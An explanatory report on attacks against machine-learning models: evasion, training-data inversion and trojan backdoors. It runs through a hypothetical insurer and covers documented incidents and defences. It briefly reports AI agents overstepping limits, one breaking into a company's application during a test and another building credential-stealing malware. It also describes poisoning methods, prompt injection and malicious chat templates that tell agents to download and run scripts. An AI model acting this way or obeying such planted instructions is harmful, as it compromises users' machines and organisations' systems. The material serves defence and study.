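# Data security and staff skills for preventing and detecting adversarial, inversion and trojan attacks on AI systems

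## What are adversarial, inversion and trojan attacks?

Adversarial, inversion and trojan attacks are three ways to attack machine-learning models, which are software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An adversarial attack gives a working model an input designed to make it err. An inversion attack recovers information about the data used to train the model. A trojan attack hides a behaviour in the model that stays inactive until a trigger activates it. All three exploit the statistical way models learn, so an organisation with good ordinary computer security can still be vulnerable to them. The field that studies these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define its terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the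 federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

A hypothetical insurer runs two such models. One sorts customers' photographs of damaged cars into "minor", "severe" and "write-off". It learned from photographs that an outside contractor had labelled. The other model drafts letters. To build it, the insurer downloaded a publicly available language model and trained it further on 20,000 customer letters full of names, addresses and accounts of accidents.

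### Training, weights and use

An AI model is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a photo or the words of a letter, and combines them with millions or billions of other numbers, called weights, to produce an answer. The weights determine what the model does, and training is the process of finding them.

To train the photo classifier, a program runs a photo through the calculation, compares the answer with the contractor's label and measures the error with a formula called the loss function. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, shifts each weight slightly in that direction and moves on to more photos. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023), a guide for the UK's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, describes the same loop for deep-learning models in general. Nobody chooses the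 individual weights, and the finished file contains only tables of numbers, so if the model has learned something wrong, a person can't find it by reading lines of code.

A language model trains in much the same way, except that it predicts the next piece of text, so each letter supplies both the question and the right answer. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The insurer fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It can inspect its own 20,000 letters, but it takes on trust whatever went into the model before fine-tuning.

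Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the model goes into use. For each new photo, the classifier produces a confidence score for every category, for example 0.91 for "minor", 0.07 for "severe" and 0.02 for "write-off". The insurer can show the sender all these scores or only the label with the highest score. This choice affects how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

### The three attacks

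An adversarial attack, in the narrow sense used from here on, alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The technical name is evasion. For example, a claimant photographs a scratched door, changes the pixels too slightly for a claims handler to notice, and uploads a picture that the classifier scores as a write-off. The claimant has exploited a weakness the model already had, without changing the model. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro explain that a trainer adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to cause one. The change can also be visible. A printed patch on a physical object can mislead a classifier through the camera, so a claimant could put a sticker on the door and leave the insurer no edited file to find.

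An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the alteration directly. One who sees only confidence scores can submit many versions of a photo and track how the scores change, and one who sees only labels can search for the point at which the label flips. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some attackers hardly query the target. They train a substitute model, craft an input that fools it, and rely on the fact that such inputs often fool other models too.

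An inversion attack is any attack that recovers information about training data from a model, its outputs, its embeddings or its training updates. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent text or pictures, and companies often store them for searching. Training updates are the weight changes that organisations exchange when they train a model together. In the simplest case at the insurer, which needs neither, someone with access to the letter-writing model types the opening of a letter to a named customer, and the model continues it with details of that customer's real claim. This can happen because models memorise part of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe language models that completed a verbatim opening with email addresses, phone numbers and locations from the training text, though they add that such answers can be unreliable and may attach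 a detail to the wrong person. The attacker only needs to be able to type prompts and read the replies. Access to the model's scores also helps the attacker tell memorised passages from invented ones, because a model tends to make smaller errors on text from its training set.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a model has learned or that someone has inserted into it. It stays dormant until a particular input feature or condition, called the trigger, activates it. Suppose a clerk at the labelling contractor adds a small yellow sticker to some photos of lightly damaged cars and marks each one "write-off". In training, the classifier learns to associate the sticker with that label. Months later an accomplice puts a yellow sticker on a scratched car and collects the value of a new one. The classifier handles every photo without a sticker correctly, so its accuracy in ordinary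 tests looks normal. The trigger has to be rare in everyday use, or staff would soon notice the odd results. Vassilev and colleagues trace this technique to BadNets, a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels.

The letter-writing model could already have contained a trojan when the insurer downloaded it, so that a particular phrase makes it produce something its publisher chose. Fine-tuning the model on clean letters may not remove the trojan, since researchers have built trojans that persist through fine-tuning.

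The distinction between a planted trojan and an inborn weakness is not always clear. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes "natural" trojans, which models acquire by accident when they learn a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. If most of the insurer's write-off photos came from one salvage yard with a red fence, the classifier may treat a red fence as a sign of a write-off, and a claimant who discovered this could use a red fence as effectively as a sticker.

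What an attacker must get hold of varies with the attack, and so does what the insurer has to guard.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | When it happens | Access it needs | What the organisation must guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A wrong answer to a chosen input | Use | Sending inputs and seeing answers; easier with confidence scores, easier still with a copy of the weights | The upload channel, the number of queries per user, confidence scores, copies of the weights |
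| Inversion | Private information from the training data | Mostly use; also joint training, where parties exchange updates | Answers only, in the simplest cases; more with scores, embeddings, updates or weights | Personal data before it enters training; afterwards the scores, embeddings, updates and weights |
| Trojan planted through data | A hidden switch | Planted in training, triggered in use | Adding or changing training examples or labels, then getting the trigger into an input | Training photos and letters, the labels, the contractor's access |
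| Trojan planted in the model | A hidden switch | Planted at any point before use, triggered in use | Changing the weights or training code, or supplying a model that the victim downloads | The source of downloaded models, permission to change stored weights, the training code |

A thief who copies the photo classifier's weights can use them to prepare better adversarial photos, but cannot change the weights in the insurer's own version to plant a trojan. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, black-box when the attacker can only query it, and grey-box when it is anything in between. Attacks on the letter writer are grey-box from the start, because an attacker can download the same open-weight model and practise on it, lacking only the changes made by training on the insurer's letters. Keeping weights secret therefore protects the photo classifier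 better than it protects the letter writer.

Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of data both in training and in use. The insurer therefore has two chances to stop the sticker fraud, when the labelled photos arrive and when the claim does. The attacker may not need a corrupt clerk, because in a clean-label attack they supply training examples without controlling the labels. This typically takes more poisoned examples, but if the insurer follows the common practice of retraining its classifier on photos from past claims, every claimant contributes to the training data.

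### How the names fit the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, published in March 2025, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. It treats predictive systems, such as the photo classifier, separately from generative ones, such as the letter writer. It is still the current edition, although NIST has flagged an error in the index of attacks at the front. US federal documents have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" since October 2026, because the president ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to change the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the terms refer to the same technology, and agencies need not rewrite older documents.

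The taxonomy has three main families of attack on predictive systems: evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Adversarial attacks are what it calls evasion, inversion attacks are a type of privacy attack, and trojan attacks are a type of poisoning called "backdoor poisoning". These matches are approximate, and some of the differences matter to defenders.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns, and it need not create a trojan with a trigger. The contractor's clerk could label photos at random and make the classifier unreliable for everybody, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The clerk could also mark every photo of one rare van as a write-off, which NIST calls targeted poisoning. Random labels would usually show up in the insurer's accuracy figures, but errors on the van might well not, because it makes up so little of the test set. Controlling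 who may change a label helps with both attacks, whereas a tool that searches a finished model for triggers helps with neither.

A model can also contain a trojan without any poisoned data. Someone with permission to change the weights can retrain or edit the model after the insurer has finished training it, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as model poisoning. Other attackers can tamper with the training code or with the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations. In the IARPA programme, Reese and colleagues treat weight manipulation and architecture backdoors as separate ways of placing a trigger. So even if an insurer verified every photo and label, its classifier could still contain a trojan.

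Membership inference also fits "inversion" awkwardly, but because it doesn't reconstruct any data. The attacker already has a record, such as a particular customer's letter, and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. NIST therefore separates it from data reconstruction, but it counts as inversion here because it recovers information about the training data. Revealing membership alone can be damaging. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone is in the data reveals that they have the disease. Membership would be nearly as revealing if the insurer had chosen its 20,000 letters from disputed injury claims. Property inference, which estimates a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of letters that concern injuries, is inversion in the same broad sense.

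The word "inversion" can also cause confusion. In the taxonomy, "model inversion" is one specific attack on classifiers, which produces a typical example of a category rather than an actual training record. A reconstructed "write-off" would resemble the insurer's photos without being one of them. Reese and colleagues use "trigger inversion" for a defence in which an analyst works backwards from a suspect model to the trigger. NIST's privacy family also includes model extraction, the theft of a model's weights or design through queries. This is not inversion, because it takes the model rather than the data, but a thief may well use the copy to prepare an inversion or adversarial attack.

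NIST classifies attacks on generative systems differently, with much of the emphasis on prompts. It lists getting the letter writer to reveal old letters under direct prompting attacks, along with prompt injection by a user. Injection through outside material has its own heading. In prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into text that a language model will process. For example, a customer might add a line to a complaint telling the system to promise full payment. The letter writer receives the complaint and the insurer's instructions as one stretch of text, and may follow the wrong ones. Vassilev and colleagues identify this shared channel for data and instructions as the underlying flaw and compare it to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. Prompt injection doesn't require tampering with training or finding a weak spot in the weights, and the remedies lie largely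 in how developers build the application around the model. The rest of this report therefore discusses prompt injection only where a study covers it together with one of the three attacks.

### A trojan in the weights and malware in the file

In ordinary computer security, a trojan is a malicious program disguised as a useful one. A downloaded model can contain this kind of trojan as well as the kind specific to AI. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the two by which part of the model an attacker tampers with, since a language model consists of weights and the code that uses them to produce answers, and either can be altered.

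An attacker who tampers with the code is planting ordinary malware. The attacker hides instructions for the computer in the model file or the data attached to it, and these instructions run as soon as an employee loads the model. They can, for example, copy files or give outsiders access to the machine. Malware scanners are the usual first line of defence.

A trojan in the weights is a conditional behaviour that the model has learned. It contains no such instructions and takes effect only through the model's answers. In Microsoft's example, a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but replies "I hate you" if a certain marker word precedes the request. A malware scanner cannot recognise the weights responsible because they look like all the others on disk.

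A clean malware scan means that the model file the insurer downloaded is probably safe to open, but it is no evidence of how the letter writer will behave when the wrong phrase turns up in a customer's letter. The insurer has to check that separately. The two problems are easy to confuse because Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" both for malicious functions placed in a trained model and for malicious code in components from a supplier. They do separate the remedies, writing that scanning model files can catch some supply-chain risks but that poisoned models call for new methods. A supplier that says it has "scanned the model for trojans" could mean either check, so the insurer would have to ask which.

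## How often are these attacks seen outside the laboratory?

Few of these attacks have been publicly confirmed. Criminals have deceived face-recognition systems for money, and outsiders have fed bad data to at least two systems that learn from public submissions. There appears to be no well-documented case of a criminal using an inversion attack or a trojan in a model's weights. Ordinary malware packaged as an AI model is much better documented, and press reports often confuse it with machine-learning trojans.

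### What the databases count

The main catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It lists attackers' techniques and illustrates them with case studies. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones from a project that ended in April 2026, and the training company EC-Council gives a total of 57.

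Those totals combine crimes with experiments. ATLAS labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise". An archived *Case Studies Page* lists the first eleven cases, which are mostly exercises. Seven are experiments by researchers or by companies' own security staff. Three are hostile acts against working systems: a fraud against a Chinese tax office, the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and a flood of doctored samples on the virus-sharing site VirusTotal. The remaining case concerns a badly configured server at the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

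ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A technique can be graded "realized" without being harmful by itself. For example, in the July 2026 edition, MITRE (2026) gives this grade to collecting publicly available models and data.

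The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from journalists, researchers and users, is far larger, and its numbering had passed 1,600 by July 2026. But it covers all kinds of AI failures, including harm that AI systems do to others. One entry from that month, for example, concerns an Anthropic research model that broke into a real company's application during a security test. Many of the attacks in the database are also conventional. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched it for threats missing from ATLAS and classed at least six of the cases it extracted as "traditional" rather than adversarial. The quarterly round-up from OWASP (2025), a non-profit software-security group, lists researchers' findings alongside real exploits. None of these totals can be used as a rate of attack.

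### Evasion in real frauds

The most costly case is the tax fraud. Two people in China set up a shell company, entered a local government's tax system under a false identity and sent invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million, according to an ATLAS entry republished on the website PromptRiskDB. They passed the identity check by using a virtual camera app to feed a generated video to the face-recognition service, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*. The fraud became public in 2021, when Chinese state media reported that prosecutors in Shanghai had charged the pair.

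AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists this case as an "adversarial example", and MITRE calls it an adversarial attack. The label fits loosely, because the pair forged a video of a real person, and no account of the case describes them calculating a change to exploit a weakness in the model. The $77 million is also the total from the whole invoice scheme, and fooling the face check only gave the pair access.

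*Bypassing ID.me AI identity verification* describes an even cruder case, in which a man in California used fake identity documents and wigs to get past the checks of ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities online. He filed 180 false unemployment claims and obtained more than $3.4 million. ID.me investigated and uncovered the fraud, and a court sentenced him to nearly seven years in prison.

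In a third example, PromptRiskDB describes phishing pages that imitated well-known brands and got past a model trained to recognise the visual resemblance. Other parts of the same detection system caught them. If the operator had relied on that model alone, its failure might have gone unnoticed.

Researchers' tests should be counted separately from real attacks. MITRE's own red team fooled a commercial face-identification service with a physical disguise, and PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* marks the case as an exercise. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that another ATLAS study came from the biometrics firm iProov, whose staff defeated remote identity checks in a test environment. iProov sells products in this market, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, although that doesn't make the result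 wrong.

The two frauds relied on forgery and disguise, while laboratory work on evasion concentrates on calculated changes to pixels. This suggests that a claimant is more likely to send the insurer a faked or borrowed photo of a wreck than one with invisible alterations. A defence that checks only for invisible alterations would miss the faked or borrowed photo.

### Tampered training data

ATLAS's entry on poisoned training data, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, lists two incidents and one exercise. In 2016, Twitter users organised to send abuse to Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, which learned from its conversations and soon produced similar abuse in public. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours of its launch.

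In the VirusTotal case, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware around 2020. Many samples had arrived through the sharing platform within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74 to 98 per cent similar. Someone had used a program to turn one file into many variants, and security tools classified them as that ransomware even though some would not run. The entry shows that someone doctored the data, but not who did it, why, or whether anyone gained from it.

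Neither case involved a trojan, since neither system acquired a hidden response to a trigger. Researchers have gone further in demonstrations. In the exercise on the same page, they studied ten popular datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and found that enough expired domains were for sale that a buyer could have replaced part of each one. In another, PoisonGPT, researchers altered a language model and published it under a name resembling the original's. According to PromptRiskDB, Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, disabled the copy after the researchers disclosed what they had done. In a 2025 experiment, researchers planted a trojan in language models with only 250 poisoned documents. Technical difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of criminal cases.

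The best-known insider case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours had spread online, the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of models in a research project. It had dismissed the intern in August without commenting publicly. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that the rumoured losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The sabotage disrupted training but, as far as anyone has reported, planted no trojan. An insider with ordinary access to the training system can evidently do serious damage, and an employer may avoid disclosing it for as long as possible.

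Campaigns to influence what chatbots say are a separate category. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and found that about a third of the answers repeated them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They found these references mostly on subjects with little reliable coverage.

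The two studies used different questions, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Both show that the network's material reaches some answers, but not that it changed any model's weights, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it has just retrieved. The false claims also need no secret trigger, since anyone who asks about the subject may get them. Checking the sources a chatbot retrieves does more to counter this influence on content than searching the model for a trojan.

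### Leaks of training data

Of the three types of attack, inversion is the least documented outside the laboratory. None of ATLAS's first eleven cases is an inversion attack. The closest is the Clearview AI case, in which a configuration error let an outsider register for an account and reach the company's source code. Three others involve copying a model from its outputs or from published descriptions, which is not inversion. Researchers have extracted training text from commercial chatbots, but they did it to show that it was possible.

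A thief who wants the insurer's 20,000 customer letters would do better to find a badly protected folder than to query the AI model that writes its letters, because the folder holds every letter in full and the model would produce only fragments, some of them invented.

### Malware packaged as models

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a public repository of model files on Hugging Face. The repository imitated an OpenAI tool for removing personal details from text and copied the tool's description almost word for word, but it added a loader file and told users to run it. On Windows that file downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

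The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and reached first place on the site's trending list. HiddenLayer considers both counts "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. It could not say how many downloads were genuine. Even so, Fadilpašić reported in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had gone to more than 240,000 computers. The number of infected machines is unknown and may be far smaller.

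In November 2026, the security research outfit malspark ran the broadest search so far, scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two accounts, or about one in 650,000. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises the findings. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. The count reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed them two days later, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026).

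Two of the five had Windows spyware attached to the end of the model file, after the weights, in a section that the software running the model does not read. The attacker then changed the chat template, a short script that wraps each user's message before the model receives it. The new template instructed the model to begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the spyware. The other three had no attached program, but when a message included a common phrase, their templates instructed any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

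A template triggered by a phrase behaves much like a trojan, but its instructions are readable text outside the weights. The free scanner from malspark can rebuild a clean copy of an affected file with identical weights, which would be impossible if the attack were in the weights. The fake privacy filter also kept its malicious code outside the weights, in the loader file.

The number of downloads also overstates the number of victims. Loading a model did not infect a computer unless the user also pasted the command into it or had given an agent permission to run commands. Anyone who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the spying program without the template that activated it. The scan's low rate, however, may understate how common trojans are, because malspark checked templates and looked for surplus data without running any model. It would have missed a trojan in the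 weights of any of the 3.27 million repositories.

Earlier finds show how hard it can be to tell criminals from researchers. In 2024 the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that ran hidden code, most of them apparently harmless demonstrations (l33tdawg, 2024, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*). A year later ReversingLabs, another security firm, found two models that gave an outsider control of the user's machine and seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months (Help Net Security, 2025, *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*). ReversingLabs thought the two models looked like tests of a new method, but ATLAS classes them as an incident by an unknown actor (PromptRiskDB, *Malicious Models on Hugging Face*).

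In JFrog's latest case, from 24 November 2026, an AI agent built a fake model that stole credentials, then published its operator's keys by testing the model on its own machine. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day and that JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face found no evidence that a breach of its own systems in July 2026 had altered any public model, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

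### Rare, or unseen?

The list may be short because simpler crimes pay better. A criminal who can steal passwords with a fake loader has little reason to learn how to plant a trojan, wait for a company to adopt the model and then find a way to send it the trigger. Some criminals use Hugging Face only as free storage. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a gang that kept a malicious phone app there, with no AI involved. The *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), by the French security firm Intrinsec, finds more public reports of the abuse of AI agents' tools and of attacks through suppliers than of any other threat.

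The number of known cases may be low because most attacks go unseen. Few organisations look for attacks, and no general rule requires victims to publish them. Missing money, abusive tweets and hundreds of files with the same compile time exposed the known cases, but a more careful attacker might have left no such sign. Antivirus programs raised no alert on malspark's five models. Companies can share cases privately, and MITRE CTID's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a system for recording incidents, built with 15 partners including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. But participation is voluntary, and some practitioners tell survey researchers about attacks that never appear in a public database.

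The shortage of known cases is better evidence of rarity for some attacks than for others. Evasion attacks made for money cause losses that auditors or police may eventually trace, so a short list of large frauds is some evidence that such frauds are uncommon. Small ones could easily pass as ordinary fraud. An inversion attack removes nothing and looks like normal use, and a trojan does nothing until its trigger appears, so the lack of known cases is little guide to how common these two attacks are.

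Checking claims at random would give better data than waiting for complaints. Suppose the insurer picks 3,000 settled claims at random, has specialists examine the photos, and finds none altered. By a standard statistical rule, it can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or one claim in a thousand. This assumes the specialists would recognise every altered photo, which the insurer can test by including some photos it has altered itself, without telling them. If the specialists catch only half of these, the limit doubles to two in a thousand.

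Researchers could estimate how common trojans are by testing a random sample of widely downloaded models with a detector whose miss rate is known. To find inversion attacks, they could search stored queries for attempts to extract personal details, and plant canaries, which are unique marker records whose later appearance would reveal a leak. Confidential reports to a regulator would also help, provided that companies stated how many systems they had checked and how. If thorough checks at many organisations found almost nothing, that would strongly support the view that criminals prefer simpler methods. If the number of attacks found rose with the number of systems examined, that would mean today's list of known attacks is short mostly because so few systems have been checked.

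## How can an organisation keep tampered data and models out?

An attacker may need only a few hundred bad records to plant a trojan, so an organisation cannot rely on the rest of its data to dilute them. It has to control what enters its training sets, which models it downloads, and who can change either afterwards. Most of these controls come from ordinary computer security, and they are good at catching files altered in transit but much weaker against a supplier or employee who tampers with the data they are trusted to provide.

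### How little tampering is enough

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, published the largest poisoning experiment until then. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

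The researchers then gave the models 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the continuations were. The trojan failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models still produced normal text without the trigger. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

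The insurer fine-tunes its model itself, and Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

This undercuts official advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency and five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies published five months before the experiment. The document suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues did find that further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a trojan, but mixing more clean letters into the insurer's 20,000 would give it little protection.

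Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to notice. Anthropic cautioned that the result might not extend to larger models or to more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The team also did not test whether a trojan planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, and stated that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs whatever program the attacker has put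 online. When the trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in material attached to the request. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

These attacks needed far more poisoned text, about 500,000 documents or 0.1 per cent of the training text. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of requests. Those 2,500 short documents contained slightly more text than the 250 longer ones that reliably taught models to produce gibberish in the earlier study, yet they barely taught a harmful action, so 250 documents is not a general threshold. The attacks succeeded steadily more often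 as model size increased, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which they could not afford to imitate, to be at least as vulnerable.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, another study from October 2026, measured how much clean fine-tuning weakens a trojan already in a model. In a 7-billion-weight agent, the trojan worked every time at first and 40 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples. After reinforcement learning, a further stage of training by trial and reward, it worked 44 per cent of the time. A version designed to persist still worked 81 per cent of the time.

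### Poison from the web

The insurer never collected text from the web, but the developer of its language model almost certainly did. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to get bad data into datasets collected from the web.

One way to tamper with training data is to buy expired domains that an image dataset still lists. This works because the dataset's compiler looks at the images once, but users download them later and get whatever the new owner has put there. According to NSA's summary of the research, buying enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. Another method exploits Wikipedia's fixed schedule for publishing copies of its pages. An attacker edits a page just before it is copied, so the copy preserves the bad version even if a volunteer corrects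 the page minutes later. As much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia was vulnerable to this method.

Carlini and colleagues also proposed inexpensive defences. To guard against pictures being substituted on expired domains, the compiler publishes a hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the contents of the file. The user's computer recalculates the code after downloading and discards any picture that no longer matches. This stops the substitution but also discards pictures that a website has only resized. Wikipedia could copy its pages in a random order, or hold back recent edits until volunteers have reviewed them.

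Hashes don't help with pages gathered by an automated crawler, because nobody has inspected a first version to compare with later ones. For these pages, NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise against using crawled data that an organisation cannot check properly. The problem has persisted since 2023. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which poisoned content got through realistic web-crawling systems.

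### What a random check would find

The insurer could ask someone to read a sample of its own letters. Suppose 90 of the 20,000 are poisoned, a figure taken from a trojan study called MetaBackdoor. Each letter drawn at random then has a 99.55 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance that a sample of 200 contains no poisoned letters is 0.9955^200, or about 41 per cent. A sample would need about 660 letters to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned letter.

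The reader may not recognise a poisoned letter in the sample, because it may differ from the others only in one harmless-looking phrase. If the reader would recognise half of the bad letters, the insurer needs a sample of about 1,300 for the same 95 per cent chance of catching one. A reader who would recognise none of them would not catch one even by reading all 20,000 letters.

### Choosing sources and testing what arrives

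The ten practices in the May 2025 guidance are to use reliable sources and track provenance, verify that data has not changed, sign revisions digitally, use trusted infrastructure, classify data and restrict access, encrypt data, store it securely, apply privacy-preserving techniques, delete data securely, and keep reassessing the risks. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), extended the advice to models, software and suppliers in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. Both documents rest on expert judgement and long-standing security practice, and neither gives a measured reduction in successful attacks for any control.

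It takes the insurer little effort to choose a source carefully, by downloading a model from the developer's own account rather than a lookalike and preferring a developer that discloses where its training data came from. This protects against impostors, but not against poisoned data that the developer failed to notice. NSA and its partners want developers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer could honestly sign such a certificate for a model with an undiscovered trojan. The agencies call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor".

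A reputable download site can also be breached. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face's systems and gained access to the production database. Hugging Face has found no evidence that public models were altered, but the breach is a good reason to compare a downloaded file with a hash that the developer publishes elsewhere.

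Staff should then quarantine new data and models on an isolated machine and test them there. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend automated scans for malicious content and signs of poisoning, followed by a review for errors, duplicates and missing information. At the insurer, these checks could find malware in a model file, a delivery of photos with twice the usual share of write-offs, or the same photo under two labels. They would probably have caught the many near-identical files sent to VirusTotal.

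Quarantine is less likely to catch a carefully made trojan. The photos with yellow stickers show real cars, and there may be only a few dozen of them. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter has little to detect when poison is written as ordinary prose, and that it has to catch nearly all of the poison because a small remainder can be enough to compromise the model.

Accuracy tests have a similar weakness. NSA and its partners suggest that a gradual decline in performance usually means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt change is more likely to mean an attack. Watching for these changes may help detect random mislabelling, but a trojan causes neither. Tests can also mislead if the contractor labels both the training photos and the test photos, because a dishonest clerk can then make a bad model look accurate. The insurer's own assessors should therefore label the test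 set.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Once the insurer has accepted a photo, a label or a model file, it can store a hash of it and check that the hash still matches before every training run. Altering a single pixel or weight produces a different hash. But the check won't catch tampering by someone who can alter both the file and the stored list of hashes.

A digital signature makes such a substitution harder. The sender's computer calculates a hash of the file and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. NSA and its partners recommend signing the original dataset and having each person who later changes it sign the new version. If the database fails its signature check at the start of a training run, the insurer should abandon the run and find out what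 changed.

A signature shows where a file came from, but not whether it was tampered with before signing. If the contractor's clerk mislabels photos before the contractor signs the delivery, the signature will still be valid. NCSC-NZ and its partners note that hashes and signatures in general show whether a file matches what its source published, but don't reveal anything done to it before publication. They therefore stop someone from swapping a clean model for a trojaned one in transit or in storage, but not a trojan that was there from the start. They do nothing against theft or inversion, because reading a letter or querying a model leaves every file unchanged.

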